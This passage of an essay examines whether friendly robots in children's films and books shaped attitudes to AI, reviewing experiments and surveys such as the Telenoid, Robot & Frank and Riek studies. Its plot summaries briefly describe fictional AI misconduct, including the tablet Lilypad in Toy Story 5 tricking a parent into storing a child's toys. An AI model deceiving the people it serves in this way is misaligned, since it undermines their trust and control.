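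Mahdi (2026) makes the same leap in *Teaching Sustainability through AI Narratives in Children's Fiction*. The paper contrasts today's caring machines with the sinister ones of earlier literature, based on close readings of four works, the oldest of which is *WALL-E*.

### Robots in older children's stories

Children's stories featured friendly machines long before Pixar. In L. Frank Baum's *Ozma of Oz* (1907), the clockwork man Tik-Tok serves and protects Dorothy. Schmidt notes in *„Aber Roboter haben kein Herz!“* ("But robots have no heart!"), a study of German children's books, that robots had become established as friendly helpers in science fiction by the 1930s and 1940s. In *The Evolution of AI Characters in Children's Literature*, Hamilton and Piper (2025) identify Lester del Rey's *The Runaway Robot* (1965) as one of the first children's novels with a robot as its main character.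 The robot, Rex, is loyal and simple. He wins his freedom, but under heavy pressure to help create a new line of robot servants.

Television and cinema reached many more children. The table lists some well-known examples and the present age of someone who was six when each first appeared.

| Story | First year | Machine | Age in 2026 of someone who was 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Jetsons* (TV) | 1962 | Rosie, a robot maid who becomes one of the family | 70 |
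| *Astro Boy* (TV) | 1963 | A robot boy who defends people | 69 |
| *Lost in Space* (TV) | 1965 | A robot that warns a boy of danger | 67 |
| *The Iron Man* (book) | 1968 | A metal giant that saves the world | 64 |
| *Star Wars* | 1977 | R2-D2 and C-3PO | 55 |
| *The Transformers* (TV) | 1984 | Two robot armies, one of which protects people | 48 |
| *Short Circuit* | 1986 | A military robot that refuses to kill | 46 |
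| *The Iron Giant* | 1999 | A metal giant that saves a town | 33 |
| *WALL-E* | 2008 | A rubbish-compacting robot | 24 |
| *Big Hero 6* | 2014 | Baymax | 18 |

Two of the 20 films in the Spanish sample retell stories from this list. *The Iron Giant* adapts Ted Hughes's *The Iron Man*, and the 2009 film *Astro Boy* revives a character who first appeared in a Japanese comic in 1952. If these films count as evidence of what Generation Z grew up with, the originals should count for Baby Boomers and Generation X.

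Older stories also mixed friendly robots with menacing ones, much as *WALL-E* and *Next Gen* do. In *The Transformers*, the evil Decepticons fight the good Autobots every week. At the start of *Lost in Space*, a saboteur programs the robot to wreck the ship and kill the family aboard. Disney's *The Black Hole* (1979) has a brave little robot with large painted eyes and a huge red one that kills a scientist with spinning blades.

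So children's robots were already friendly when today's older adults were young. Friendly robots may have become more common or more lovable since then, but nobody has coded the old and new programmes by the same rules. The popular claim depends on childhood impressions lasting. If impressions from the age of six last a lifetime, Rosie should have made many 70-year-olds comfortable with robots. A defender of the claim could argue that seeing the Terminator later changed older people's impressions, but then *M3GAN* could also change the impressions young people got from Baymax.

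### Baymax and Ron

Recent films with a friendly robot do not always present the technology around it favorably. *Big Hero 6* and *Ron's Gone Wrong* (2021) are both about a lonely boy and a white, rounded robot, but they give children quite different reasons to like the robot.

In *Big Hero 6*, a student, Tadashi, builds a robot named Baymax to care for the sick and then dies in a fire. Baymax switches on when Tadashi's younger brother, Hiro, hurts his foot. Baymax scans Hiro, diagnoses grief, looks up the treatment and contacts Hiro's friends. He can't switch himself off until Hiro says he is satisfied with the care. Hiro wants to catch whoever caused the fire, so he gives Baymax armour and adds a second chip with fighting moves.

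When Hiro learns that the culprit is Tadashi's professor, he pulls out Baymax's healthcare chip and orders him to destroy the man. Baymax's eyes turn red, and he throws aside the friends who try to stop him. He becomes gentle again only when one of them puts the chip back. Baymax later refuses to let Hiro remove the chip again, and plays him recordings of Tadashi's many failed attempts to make Baymax work.

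Baymax is safe because a kind person programmed him, and he becomes dangerous within seconds when an angry one changes the program. The Spanish researchers marked him as obeying Asimov's laws and did not mark a machine rebellion. The second judgement is fair, since Baymax was following orders, but the first is harder to defend because he spends a minute or so trying to kill someone. A thoughtful ten-year-old could leave the film fond of Baymax and aware that his behaviour depends on who controls the chip.

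In *Ron's Gone Wrong*, a company called Bubble sells the B-Bot, a robot that collects a child's data, learns the child's tastes and finds other children with similar tastes. Barney is the only pupil at his school without one. His family eventually buys him a damaged one, Ron, who can't connect to the network and has hardly any data. Ron knows only names beginning with A, so he calls Barney "Absalom". He also lacks the other B-Bots' safety controls, and attacks the bullies who torment Barney.

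Ron knows nothing about Barney, so Barney has to teach him how to be a friend, and finds that he must take an interest in Ron too. Children with working B-Bots don't have to do this. Their robots supply them with entertainment and followers, and in the playground the children mostly look at their own machines. One of Bubble's executives wants to crush Ron to protect the company's share price, and uses the cameras in children's B-Bots to hunt for him. In the end, Ron gives up his separate existence so that his faulty code can spread to every B-Bot, which leaves Barney with human friends but no robot.

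An ordinary B-Bot is a commercial AI companion with a plastic body, and it resembles today's companion apps more closely than Baymax does. The film presents the robot as lovable and its maker as a company to be wary of. A child could come away comfortable with robots but distrustful of the businesses that sell them. Freire-Sánchez and colleagues' coding cannot capture this difference because it covers the robot's behavior but not the company behind it.

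### Books

Children's books are similarly divided. Those for the youngest readers mostly portray robots as friends, while many of those for teenagers warn about technology.

Schmidt studied nine German books for beginning readers, published between 2007 and 2018. In a striking number of them, the robot is a loyal friend and rescuer. It helps with everyday worries, protects a child from bullies or even takes the place of a cuddly toy. In one series, a boy called Tim and a giant robot called Beta trust each other completely, and Tim has to help when Beta's batteries run down. The same series also has evil robots that speak in staccato and want to break into the human world to destroy it.

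The other books portray robots' abilities more sceptically. Herr von Blech ("Mr Tin") longs for a human heart, so his young friend puts a slice of bread in his toaster stomach to give him a warm feeling. He is sweet, naive and a lot of trouble to look after. In *Mein Onkel, der Roboter* ("My Uncle the Robot"), a robot passes for a boy's uncle at a meeting with his teacher, then falls to pieces after drinking a glass of water. *Pepe und der Pups-Roboter* ("Pepe and the Fart Robot") is an environmental fable in which children stop walking because machines carry them everywhere. The exhaust turns the town grey until the children park the machines in the playground and climb on them.

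Schmidt thinks that most of these books use robots without much critical reflection, and finds that a robot hardly ever competes with human intelligence. In *D032 N07 C0MpU73*, Varga and Adams (2022) examine three English-language picture books from 2016 and 2018. They observe that robots in children's stories can be friendly, helpful and unthreatening, unlike those in the *Terminator* films. Neither study includes older picture books, so neither can show a change over time.

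In novels for somewhat older children, the good robot is often an exception among robots. Peter Brown's *The Wild Robot* (2016) follows Roz, a service robot who wakes on a remote island with no people. She learns from the animals, raises an orphaned gosling, and decides that perhaps her purpose is simply to help others. Hamilton and Piper point out that the other robots that arrive at the end are aggressive, and that the animals and Roz destroy them all before any can develop as she did.

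Lovable robots in films are also often exceptions among robots. A lightning strike makes the robot in *Short Circuit* gentle, Ron in *Ron's Gone Wrong* is defective, and the two helpful robots in *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* are damaged. WALL-E has developed a personality over 700 years alone. These characters may teach children that one unusual robot is lovable while robots in general are dull or dangerous. If so, children who love WALL-E may not feel the same affection for a machine that works as its manufacturer intended.

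Kirsty Applebaum's *TrooFriend* (2020) is the novel closest to present-day AI companions. Ivy is a child-sized android sold as a substitute for human friends. In her rules, she is "your perfect friend", who does not bully, harm or lie. She gradually questions her programming and becomes someone in her own right, though she meets others like herself only near the end. Hamilton and Piper suggest asking whether two AI characters in such a story talk to each other about something other than humanity, a test modelled on the Bechdel test for women in films. They think few children's books would pass. By this standard, the stories are more about what a child might want from AI than about AI itself.

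Novels for teenagers are much less positive about technology. Noga Applebaum surveyed about 200 science fiction novels for young people published between 1980 and 2008. *Representations of Technology in Science Fiction for Young People* (2010), a review of the resulting book for the International Research Society for Children's Literature, reports that the vast majority are ambivalent about new technology at best, and many demonise it. Very few treat it as neither good nor bad in itself. All the novels about cloning end by rejecting human cloning as a way to develop society.

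Readers who were 12 when these novels came out were born between 1968 and 1996, which includes most of Generation X and every Millennial. Science fiction written for Millennials was largely suspicious of technology, although they are popularly described as having grown up with friendly technology. Noga Applebaum attributes this suspicion to adults' belief that children belong with nature and their fear of being less skilled with computers than their own children. Applebaum's book discusses only about a quarter of the novels in any detail, so readers must take much of its overall judgement on trust.

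A Swedish study found a similar pattern for more recent readers. Karlstad University's *Dangerous technology in children's literature* (2024) describes a doctoral thesis by Jakob Olsson, who examined 249 books for children and young adults published from 2000 to 2019. Technology became a more ordinary part of the stories over those years, but critical portrayals clearly outnumbered positive ones. Stories that feature social media are often about something bad happening to a young girl, while those with video games may show somebody playing too much and wanting to stop.

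These two surveys cover technology in general, including clones, phones and games, so they don't contradict the studies of friendly robots. Together, the surveys and studies suggest that children's authors treat robots with faces much more kindly than screens and networks. AI companions mostly appear on screens, so if young people applied what they read to chatbots, the warnings about social media would fit better than the story of Herr von Blech. But young people may not have believed those warnings. The reviewer of Noga Applebaum's book expects readers who know more about technology than the adults around them to hesitate to accept stories that criticize things they enjoy.

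### New releases since 2024

The film version of *The Wild Robot* (2024) reached cinemas nearly two years after ChatGPT appeared. The Christian Science Monitor's *In 'The Wild Robot,' a five-star fable for our AI age* (2024) likens the film to *The Iron Giant* and compares Roz with the android in *Bicentennial Man*, another robot designed to serve. In the British Film Institute's *There is another way*, director Chris Sanders recalls that a conversation with Peter Brown gave him a guiding idea, that kindness can be a survival skill. Roz starts out with clean, hard surfaces and slowly takes on the painted look of the forest, which Hamilton and Piper read as depicting her development from tool to mother. The danger comes from her manufacturer, which sends another robot to bring her back along with everything she has learned, so children can love the robot while fearing the company, as in *Ron's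 Gone Wrong*.

*Wallace & Gromit: Vengeance Most Fowl*, shown on British television at Christmas 2024, is more about everyday dependence on gadgets. Wallace, an inventor who relies on machines even to make tea, builds a cheerful robot gnome to do the gardening. A criminal penguin hacks into it and switches its setting from good to evil. The gnome has no wishes of its own, and the trouble begins because Wallace trusted a connected device and ignored his dog's doubts about it.

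In *Toy Story 5* (2026), eight-year-old Bonnie has trouble making friends, so her parents give her Lilypad, a talking tablet shaped like a frog. Lilypad sends a friend request to a classmate, which leads to a sleepover and then to a group chat where the other girls mock Bonnie. Lilypad is convinced that the old toys are holding Bonnie back, so she tricks Bonnie's father into putting them in storage. She later regrets the harm and helps the toys bring Bonnie together with another girl who likes to play. Lilypad means well but is wrong about what a child needs, which is a more realistic worry about AI companions than a robot uprising.

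Kenna Harris, the co-director of *Toy Story 5*, told The Walt Disney Company that the story began as "binary good vs. evil" and changed because technology isn't going away. Critics disagreed about the result. Hardawar (2026), in *Toy Story 5 is a surprisingly thoughtful critique of technology*, approved of a story in which technology isn't always bad and parents need to do more. Spilde (2026), in *"Toy Story 5" can't conquer tech*, complained that the film refuses to disparage devices at a critical moment. The reviewer in BFI's *Toy Story 5* thought that computers could never have been the outright villain, given how Pixar makes its money.

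Andrew Stanton, who directed *Toy Story 5*, had already mixed affection and warning in this way in *WALL-E*. That film supposedly taught a generation to feel at ease with AI, but it also shows what might happen to people who are too comfortable with it. The critic in WNYC's *'Toy Story 5' surges into the digital age* recalls that it mocked too much screen time. Machines meet all the needs of its human characters, who float about a spaceship in reclining chairs, talk to one another through screens, and have almost forgotten how to walk.

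Picture books have begun to deal with AI by name. In *Bella Built a Robot*, two friends make robots and discover their limits. The robots can bake cakes and play football, but dressing up baffles them, and they insist that magic isn't real. Its writers explain in The Bookseller that they wanted to avoid making AI a "bogey monster". Children at their school visits loved the robots but protested loudly at the claim that magic isn't real. When the writers asked a primary-school group to picture a scene in a story, the children replied that they didn't need to because AI could do it for them.

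## Experiments that show people a robot story

The third claim in the chain is that friendly robots on screen changed how viewers feel about real AI. Asking people what they have watched cannot show this. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, people who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes to robots, but people who like robots may choose to watch more films about them. An experiment avoids this problem by assigning the story at random. If the groups are large enough, they should be alike in other ways, so a later difference in attitude probably comes from the story.

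### A short story about the Telenoid

The Telenoid is a remote-controlled android the size of a large puppet, with a bald white head and stumps for arms and legs. It transmits the voice of a human operator and copies the operator's expressions. Martina Mara, Markus Appel and their colleagues introduced it to 75 visitors at the Ars Electronica Center, a technology museum in Linz, Austria. The visitors were 17 to 68 years old, and none had encountered the robot before.

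Some visitors, chosen at random, read a one-page science fiction story in which the Telenoid helps two people talk to each other. Others read a one-page leaflet, and the rest read nothing. The story and the leaflet covered the same points about the robot's looks, functions and purpose, such as keeping elderly people in touch with their families. Each visitor then sat with the Telenoid on their lap and talked with it for five minutes. The operator, a museum employee, asked everyone the same questions without knowing what each visitor had read.

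*Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015) reports that only the story made the robot less eerie. Mara, Appel and colleagues report a similar pattern in *Tell Me Your Story, Robot* for two other reactions, which visitors rated from 1 to 7.

| Read beforehand | How useful the robot seemed | Willingness to get one and use it |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 5.24 | 3.95 |
| Leaflet | 4.50 | 2.74 |
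| Nothing | 3.92 | 2.94 |

What visitors had read accounted for 19% of the variation in how useful they found the robot and 11% of the variation in their willingness to have one. Those are sizeable effects for a single page of fiction. But with only about 25 people in each group, an effect has to look large to reach statistical significance, so the true effects are probably smaller. Even after reading the story, the average reader was neutral about having a Telenoid at home, with a score around 4, the middle of the scale.

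Mara and Appel think the story reduced eeriness by making the robot seem more human-like. In the uncanny valley, greater likeness can also make a robot eerier, so their explanation is most plausible if visitors already saw the Telenoid as close to human, or if they took "human-like" to mean something warmer, such as having a personality. Visitors also rated eeriness and human-likeness after the same meeting, so finding the robot less creepy might instead have led them to rate it as more human-like.

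The story was about the robot that visitors were about to meet. If stories work by giving people a mental model, they should work best in this situation, and a story about a different robot might have had no effect. The museum employee also supplied every word the robot said, so the story made visitors more willing to accept something closer to a device for talking with another person than to an AI companion.

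In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent* (2013), Darling, Nandy and Breazeal asked people to hit a Hexbug, a small toy robot, with a mallet. They measured what people did as well as what they said. People who had first read a story about the Hexbug's experiences hesitated more. A story can evidently make people sympathise with a machine, though someone could feel sorry for a toy and still not want to talk to an AI.

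### *Robot & Frank*

The experiment closest to the popular claim used a whole feature film. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films from 2012. *Robot & Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia who becomes friends with his care robot. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has no robots, is about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. The students were 21 on average, and the researchers excluded anyone who already knew of either film. The students answered questions about robots that care for elderly people after the film and again about 16 days later.

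The robot film made no detectable difference to whether students would buy or use such a robot. Those who had watched it scored 0.16 points higher on a five-point scale, with a margin of error from about −0.3 to +0.7. The film did help them picture such a robot more clearly, raising their clarity scores by one point out of five.

Appel and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the routes it might have taken. For each extra point of clarity in their idea of care robots, students tended to rate the robots 0.38 points higher on fit with their own principles. For each extra point of fit, they were 0.79 points more willing to use the robots. Multiplying the three steps gives 1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 = 0.30 points of extra willingness, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.70. Because the interval excludes zero, they conclude that science fiction leads to greater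 acceptance of the technology.

However, the routes in this kind of analysis have to add up to the total effect, so the last row of the table is the total minus the published figures.

| Effect of the robot film on willingness | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Direct, by neither clarity nor fit | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Through clarity and then fit | 0.30 | 0.32 |
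| Through clarity alone or fit alone | −0.17 | −0.22 |

By these estimates, the film increased willingness through one route, but a second route cancelled more than half of that increase. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a technology better can also put people off it. *Robot & Frank* gives viewers some reason to be put off, since Frank teaches his robot to pick locks and takes it along on burglaries. The study had so few students that the negative figures could also be noise.

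Random assignment supports only the first step in the chain. Students were randomly assigned to a film, so the film did give them a clearer idea of care robots. The later steps depend on how clear each student's idea became and how well robots suited their principles, which were not randomly assigned. Those steps are therefore correlations, with the same weakness as surveys of film viewing. For example, a student who had always liked gadgets might have scored high on fit and willingness after either film.

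Some of the questions also overlap. One item on fit was whether students were reluctant to imagine service robots supporting elderly people, and one on willingness was whether they could imagine using a service robot when they were old and needed care. Answers to such similar questions will agree closely even if neither attitude causes the other. An item on clarity was whether students could name several chores that a robot might do for an elderly person, which anyone could do after watching a robot look after Frank for an hour and a half.

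The sample is also too small to show that the film had no effect. The researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a change in willingness only if the film shifted it by at least about 0.7 points, which would be a large effect for one film. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few people to detect the total effect.

The study also measured narrative transportation, or how absorbed viewers were in the story. Students rated both films at about 5.2 out of 7, and their absorption made no detectable difference to the results. The findings don't support the idea that the most absorbed viewers change the most, but a sample of 56 could easily be too small to detect such a difference. The clearer picture of care robots had hardly faded after two weeks.

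### The same robots, labelled real or fictional

People know that WALL-E is made up, which could limit how much he affects their views of robots. *Attitudes toward robots* (Naneva, 2021) tested the effect of that knowledge on its own. In an online experiment, 136 adults watched the same six-minute video of three real care robots doing jobs such as grocery shopping. About half had read that it came from a documentary for a robotics conference. The others had read that it came from a short film for a science fiction festival and that the robots were remote-controlled props.

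People approved more of using the robots when the description called them real (3.79 out of 5) than when it called them fictional (3.24). The "real" group was also less negative about interacting with robots in general. But the two groups reported similar anxiety about dealing with the robots (2.61 and 2.77 out of 5), and anxiety is the measure closest to comfort.

The descriptions were not very convincing. Of the people who read that the robots were fictional, 53% still believed they were real. Naneva also excluded 70 of the 230 participants for spending under 18 seconds on the page with the description, a limit set after the planned one proved unsuitable. Because every participant read one of the two descriptions, the experiment can't show whether calling the robots fictional made people less keen to use them or calling them real made people keener. It may also be reasonable to be less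 keen on using a robot that doesn't exist.

In a second experiment, Naneva showed people pictures of either fictional robots, such as C-3PO, or real ones, such as Honda's Asimo. The real robots again produced more favorable attitudes, but this time in people's automatic associations with robots rather than their stated opinions. The descriptions of the video had affected stated opinions but not automatic associations. If fiction had a dependable effect on attitudes, it should have shown up on the same measure both times.

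Naneva's interviews suggest that fiction is nonetheless part of people's idea of a robot, and that this idea affects how they feel about robots. In the video experiment, for example, participants watched three real robots for six minutes and then answered questions about robots in general. Thirty-nine said they had been thinking of a particular robot or experience, and 19 of them mentioned fictional robots.

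For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest aged 19 to 23. The students easily imagined a terrible future with AI and often named *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Their ideas of a good future were vague and drew on few films. One student mentioned *WALL-E*, but as an example of a bad future in which people sit at home all day with nothing useful to do. Most did not treat the films as forecasts, but thought milder versions of the same problems could be real. These students still turned to hostile robots for examples, even though Generation Z supposedly learned from friendly ones.

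### Frightening stories

To test whether friendly stories make people more comfortable with AI and frightening ones make them less so, researchers could give some people a friendly story and others a frightening one. The closest experiment in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and AI, is a 2021 survey experiment by Bingaman and colleagues. They used text and pictures, including film images, to present AI either as a source of social progress or as a Pandora's box. The presentation affected people's support for developing AI and for banning it. But participants also read an argument, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the film images.

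Pintér also describes a study in which Young and Carpenter questioned 1,000 Americans in 2013 about autonomous weapons. Neither the wording of the questions nor a reminder of science fiction made a significant difference by itself. People who watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the researchers had first reminded them of the genre. A brief reminder may therefore do little more than bring to mind what people have already absorbed, roughly as cultivation theory would predict.

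In a third study from the review, Kumar and Rukmini questioned 128 engineering students who had watched science fiction films and read an article about humans and robots. Nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. As Pintér points out, the study does not establish what the students thought beforehand, so the films may not have changed their views.

In *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Brandt showed 102 American students aged 18 to 25 some or all of a twelve-minute plot from "White Christmas", an episode of *Black Mirror*. In the plot, a company copies a woman's mind to run her smart home, and a trainer breaks the copy's will with weeks of isolation. Students saw the first four and a half minutes, the first ten, or all twelve. Those who saw all of it felt more concern for the copy than those who saw only the beginning. But the two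 groups did not differ in their views on whether humanity would be better off with sentient AI, whether people should be able to own it, or whether it deserves protection from cruelty.

Every student saw at least the opening, in which the copy finds out what she is, so the experiment compared seeing more of the story with seeing less. The opening alone might have changed everyone's views. In the episode, the AI is the victim and the people are the threat, so the result can't be compared with the effect of a friendly robot. But like the Hexbug study, it suggests that stories readily create sympathy for a particular machine. It is much less clear whether that sympathy extends to AI in general, as the popular claim requires.

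### Robots with minds and invented lives

Characters like WALL-E, who falls in love, and Baymax, who seems to care about Hiro, might make viewers more comfortable with machines by making it easier to believe that a machine could have a mind. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) used videos to change whether people believed that robots could be conscious. People encouraged to believe it thought they would be more comfortable in shops and restaurants where robots serve customers, and they found the idea of a robot companion more appealing. They also saw robots as a greater threat to what makes humans distinctive, but no more of a threat to safety or jobs.

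This fits the Telenoid result, in which the robot seemed more human and less eerie after a story. It also suggests that fiction could make people comfortable with AI for a poor reason. Someone who warms to a chatbot because films have made it easy to imagine that it has feelings may be relying on feelings it doesn't have.

In the most recent experiment with children, *Fictional vs. Factual Robot Tutor Dialogue Can Shape Child Social-Emotional Learning*, Wright, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 52 pupils aged 9 and 10 at schools in Chicago. Some had four lessons over two weeks on solving problems with other people, taught by a robot that ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large language model. The fictional version of the robot talked about its friends and feelings, and told the example stories as if they had happened to it. The factual version told the same stories about other people and said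 that it had no friends or emotions. A control group had no robot lessons.

Pupils taught by either robot improved more than the control group in the skills the lessons covered. During the lessons, pupils used more of the ideas they were learning when they talked to the factual robot. Wright and colleagues conclude that the invented life may be unnecessary for learning, and may even hinder it. They also cite an earlier experiment in which children trusted a robot less if it told them it was a machine. An invented personality might therefore increase a child's trust in a robot without making it a better teacher.

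### One more story

No participants in these experiments had grown up without fictional robots. In Naneva's study, the typical adult reported about five encounters with them in the past year. The control group for *Robot & Frank* consisted of students in their early twenties, most of whom had presumably seen many robots on screen. Such experiments measure the effect of one more story on people who already know dozens. That effect could be close to zero even if the first few stories, at age five, had a large one. It could also be large but wear off within months, which the experiments could not show because the longest follow-up was about two weeks.

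Nearly all the participants in these experiments were adults, although the popular claim is about impressions from early childhood. Wright and colleagues studied schoolchildren, but they tested an invented personality rather than a film. The Telenoid study included people aged 17 to 68, but with about 25 in each group, it was too small to show whether the story worked better on younger participants.

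The stories that made people more accepting were sympathetic and closely matched the machine in question. People read about the Telenoid before meeting it, or watched a care robot before answering questions about care robots. The match is much looser for a child who watches *WALL-E* and later uses ChatGPT.

A robot's body and its abilities may affect people differently. In *I saw it on YouTube*, researchers showed 160 people popular online videos of real robots, four from Boston Dynamics and one of a Roomba vacuum cleaner. Human-like abilities seemed to make people see a mind in a robot more than its appearance did, while appearance may have drawn more compassion. A chatbot has the abilities without the appearance, so people may see a mind in it without feeling the same compassion.

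A better test would show each child a film with a friendly AI, a frightening AI or no AI, let the children talk to a chatbot, and question them again a year later. It would have to be much larger than the existing studies, in which only 29 people watched *Robot & Frank*. Suppose that a friendly film adds 5 points to comfort on a 100-point scale, as in the invented example of WALL-E's effect, and that scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. Each group would then need about 390 children for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

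## What audiences think of fictional robots and of real ones

Unlike an experiment with a single story, a survey can cover everything people have seen and which characters they remember and like. Surveys are weaker evidence of cause and effect, but they can also test the second claim in the chain, that young people know the friendly robots and older people mostly know the hostile ones.

### The robots people remember

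A researcher at West Virginia University asked 410 American adults, aged 46 on average, to name robot characters from memory. They could list up to three from film and television, three from print and three from games. The screen characters they named most often were R2-D2 and C-3PO, the Terminator, WALL-E and the Transformers. Some people listed real products instead, mainly Alexa, Siri and the Roomba.

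They also rated how good each character was and how much sympathy they felt for it, both from 1 to 7. WALL-E, Baymax, R2-D2 and the Iron Giant were among the characters with the highest sympathy ratings, but so were the Terminator and Ultron, the villain of *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. The two ratings correlated at 0.61, so people tended to feel more sympathy for the robots they thought were good, with plenty of exceptions. The Terminator's high rating may be partly due to *Terminator 2*, in which he is the hero.

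Older people remember much the same robots. *The Hollywood robot syndrome* (Sundar, Waddell and Jung, 2016) surveyed 379 people with an average age of 66 and asked them to list up to three films with a robot. According to Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, the robots they recalled most included WALL-E, the Terminator, the droids of *Star Wars*, and robots from *Transformers*, *I, Robot*, *Bicentennial Man* and two much older titles, *Lost in Space* and *Forbidden Planet*. Most of those robots are friendly. The youngest respondents were about 52 when *WALL-E* came out, so those who remembered it may have watched it with grandchildren.

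This counts against the popular claim, which assumes that older people's picture of robots comes from HAL and the Terminator. HAL is not on Penn State's list, although the question was about robots and some people may not count a ship's computer as one.

A younger group was also familiar with both kinds. In *Great Expectations*, Horstmann and Krämer (2019) asked 433 Europeans, aged 29 on average, which of 25 robot characters from a list of 16 films and series they remembered. Participants rated each one on a slider from negative to positive. The researchers then grouped the characters whose ratings rose and fell together.

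| Seen as positive | Seen as negative | Mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| R2-D2, C-3PO and BB-8 (*Star Wars*) | Both Terminators | Roy Batty, Rachael and K (*Blade Runner* films) |
| WALL-E | HAL 9000 | Dolores and Maeve (*Westworld*) |
| Number 5 (*Short Circuit*) | The Machines (*The Matrix*) | Ava (*Ex Machina*) |
| Bumblebee (*Transformers*) | Megatron (*Transformers*) | Sonny (*I, Robot*) |
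| Data (*Star Trek*) | Ultron, the Cylons (*Battlestar Galactica*) | Robby (*Forbidden Planet*) |
| David (*A.I.*) | The other robots in *I, Robot* and *Short Circuit* | |

The average participant remembered 4.3 of the eight positive characters and 3.3 of the nine negative ones. So these young adults knew the friendly robots somewhat better, but they also grew up with the hostile ones.

People think of different characters when asked about AI. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction. Of these, 35 people named the Terminator or Skynet, 15 named *I, Robot* or its star, 12 named the film *A.I.*, 10 named HAL or *2001*, and five named *Star Trek*. WALL-E and Baymax were not among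 the five most common science fiction answers. A child may well think of WALL-E as a robot and never connect him with the software on a phone.

Amazon's Alexa came up 45 times, more often than the Terminator. That is less surprising given how familiar voice assistants already were. The University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) reports that almost half of Americans said they used one.

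Brewer and colleagues also found no detectable age difference in who mentioned science fiction. They did not report which characters each age group named, so young people could still have thought of friendlier ones.

Counting the films people have watched also misses much of what they know about fictional AI. In the Budapest interviews by Vicsek and Pinter, 45 of the 60 students did not like science fiction, yet 50 brought it up without being asked. One student had never seen *The Terminator* but still felt influenced by it. Others had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from friends and internet jokes. Young people can presumably pick up ideas about WALL-E in the same way.

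### Favourite robots by age

Most polls of favourite robots are casual, and few report age. Hsu's *Star Wars Droids Top Sci-Fi Robots Survey* describes one that does, an online poll of Americans commissioned in 2017 by Conversica, which sells conversational AI for marketing. Among people aged 18 to 34, WALL-E and R2-D2 were roughly tied as favourite. Among those aged 35 to 44, C-3PO came first. Hsu gives no result for anyone older.

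The poll suggests that the younger and older groups had different friendly robots. Younger people were fonder of WALL-E, which seems to fit the popular claim, but C-3PO is friendly too, and he was on cinema screens when the older group were small children. WALL-E also did well among people aged 25 to 34, who were about 16 to 25 when his film came out, so their affection can't have begun in early childhood.

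The bigger contrast was between men and women. WALL-E was the favourite of 17.3% of women but only 8% of men, who were keener on HAL and on Bender, the hard-drinking robot in *Futurama*. Yet in the survey by Brewer and colleagues, women supported AI less than men did, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 4, even after the researchers accounted for education, income and reliance on technology. This is the opposite of what one might expect if affection for WALL-E made people comfortable with AI. However, other differences between men and women, or between young and old, could easily outweigh the effect of a film.

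None of this is strong evidence, because almost 48% of the people in the Conversica poll chose "none of the above" over its six candidates. Rankings also depend on who votes. Data from *Star Trek* came last in that poll but second in the Museum of Science Fiction's *R2-D2 Wins October Poll*, with 22% of the vote, one point behind R2-D2.

People may like a fictional robot without wanting it in their homes. Ubergizmo's *R2D2 Most Popular Fictional Robot* (2010) reports a poll by the robot maker Willow Garage, which drew more than 500 votes from its followers. About 65% liked HAL and 61% liked the Terminator, compared with 59% for C-3PO. Rosie, the harmless maid from *The Jetsons*, came last with 28%. HAL also came seventh in BFI's *The Best Sci-Fi Characters of All Time*. People evidently vote for a good character even if it harms people. Voters in these polls were not asked which robots they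 feared, which would be more useful here.

### Seeing more robots

Several surveys have tested whether people who know more fictional robots feel better about real ones. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and gave them a standard questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. About half the films had a mainly positive robot and half a mainly negative one.

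The more films people had seen, the less negative their attitudes were. The correlation was −0.28, so the number of films accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. People who had seen *The Terminator* or *2001*, which feature hostile machines, were no more negative than people who had not, once the researchers took the other films into account.

Riek and colleagues also found that better attitudes toward robots were associated with each of three films that portray robots positively, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*. Each correlation was only 0.12 or 0.13 and accounts for less than 2% of the variation, so these results only weakly support the popular claim.

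The statistics are also weaker than they look. When researchers test 12 films at once, some will probably appear to matter by luck, so they commonly divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 12, giving 0.004. Riek and colleagues report making such a correction, but their published test statistics correspond to uncorrected p-values of about 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so none of the three films would meet the corrected threshold. Three such results out of 12 are still more than luck would usually produce, so some of the films may matter, but it would be rash to single out *WALL-E*.

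The participants' ages are a further problem. The youngest was 19 in 2010, and so about 17 when *WALL-E* reached cinemas. Any effect the film had on them came well after early childhood.

Sundar and colleagues surveyed older adults and found that those who recalled more robot films were less anxious about robots. Less anxious people were also more willing to use one. Penn State reports that the link held regardless of what the film robots were like, which surprised the researchers. According to them, even remembering a threatening robot such as the Terminator seemed to help.

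All 379 people in that analysis had remembered at least one film (160 listed one, 129 listed two and 90 listed three), so the survey can't show whether people who remembered some robots were less anxious than people who remembered none. Listing three films also takes a good memory, and people in their sixties and seventies with sharp memories may be less anxious about new machines for that reason alone.

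These two results fit mere exposure better than cultivation, since seeing either friendly or hostile robots seems to be associated with comfort. Mere exposure gives no reason to expect young people to be more comfortable than older people, who have had longer to see robots.

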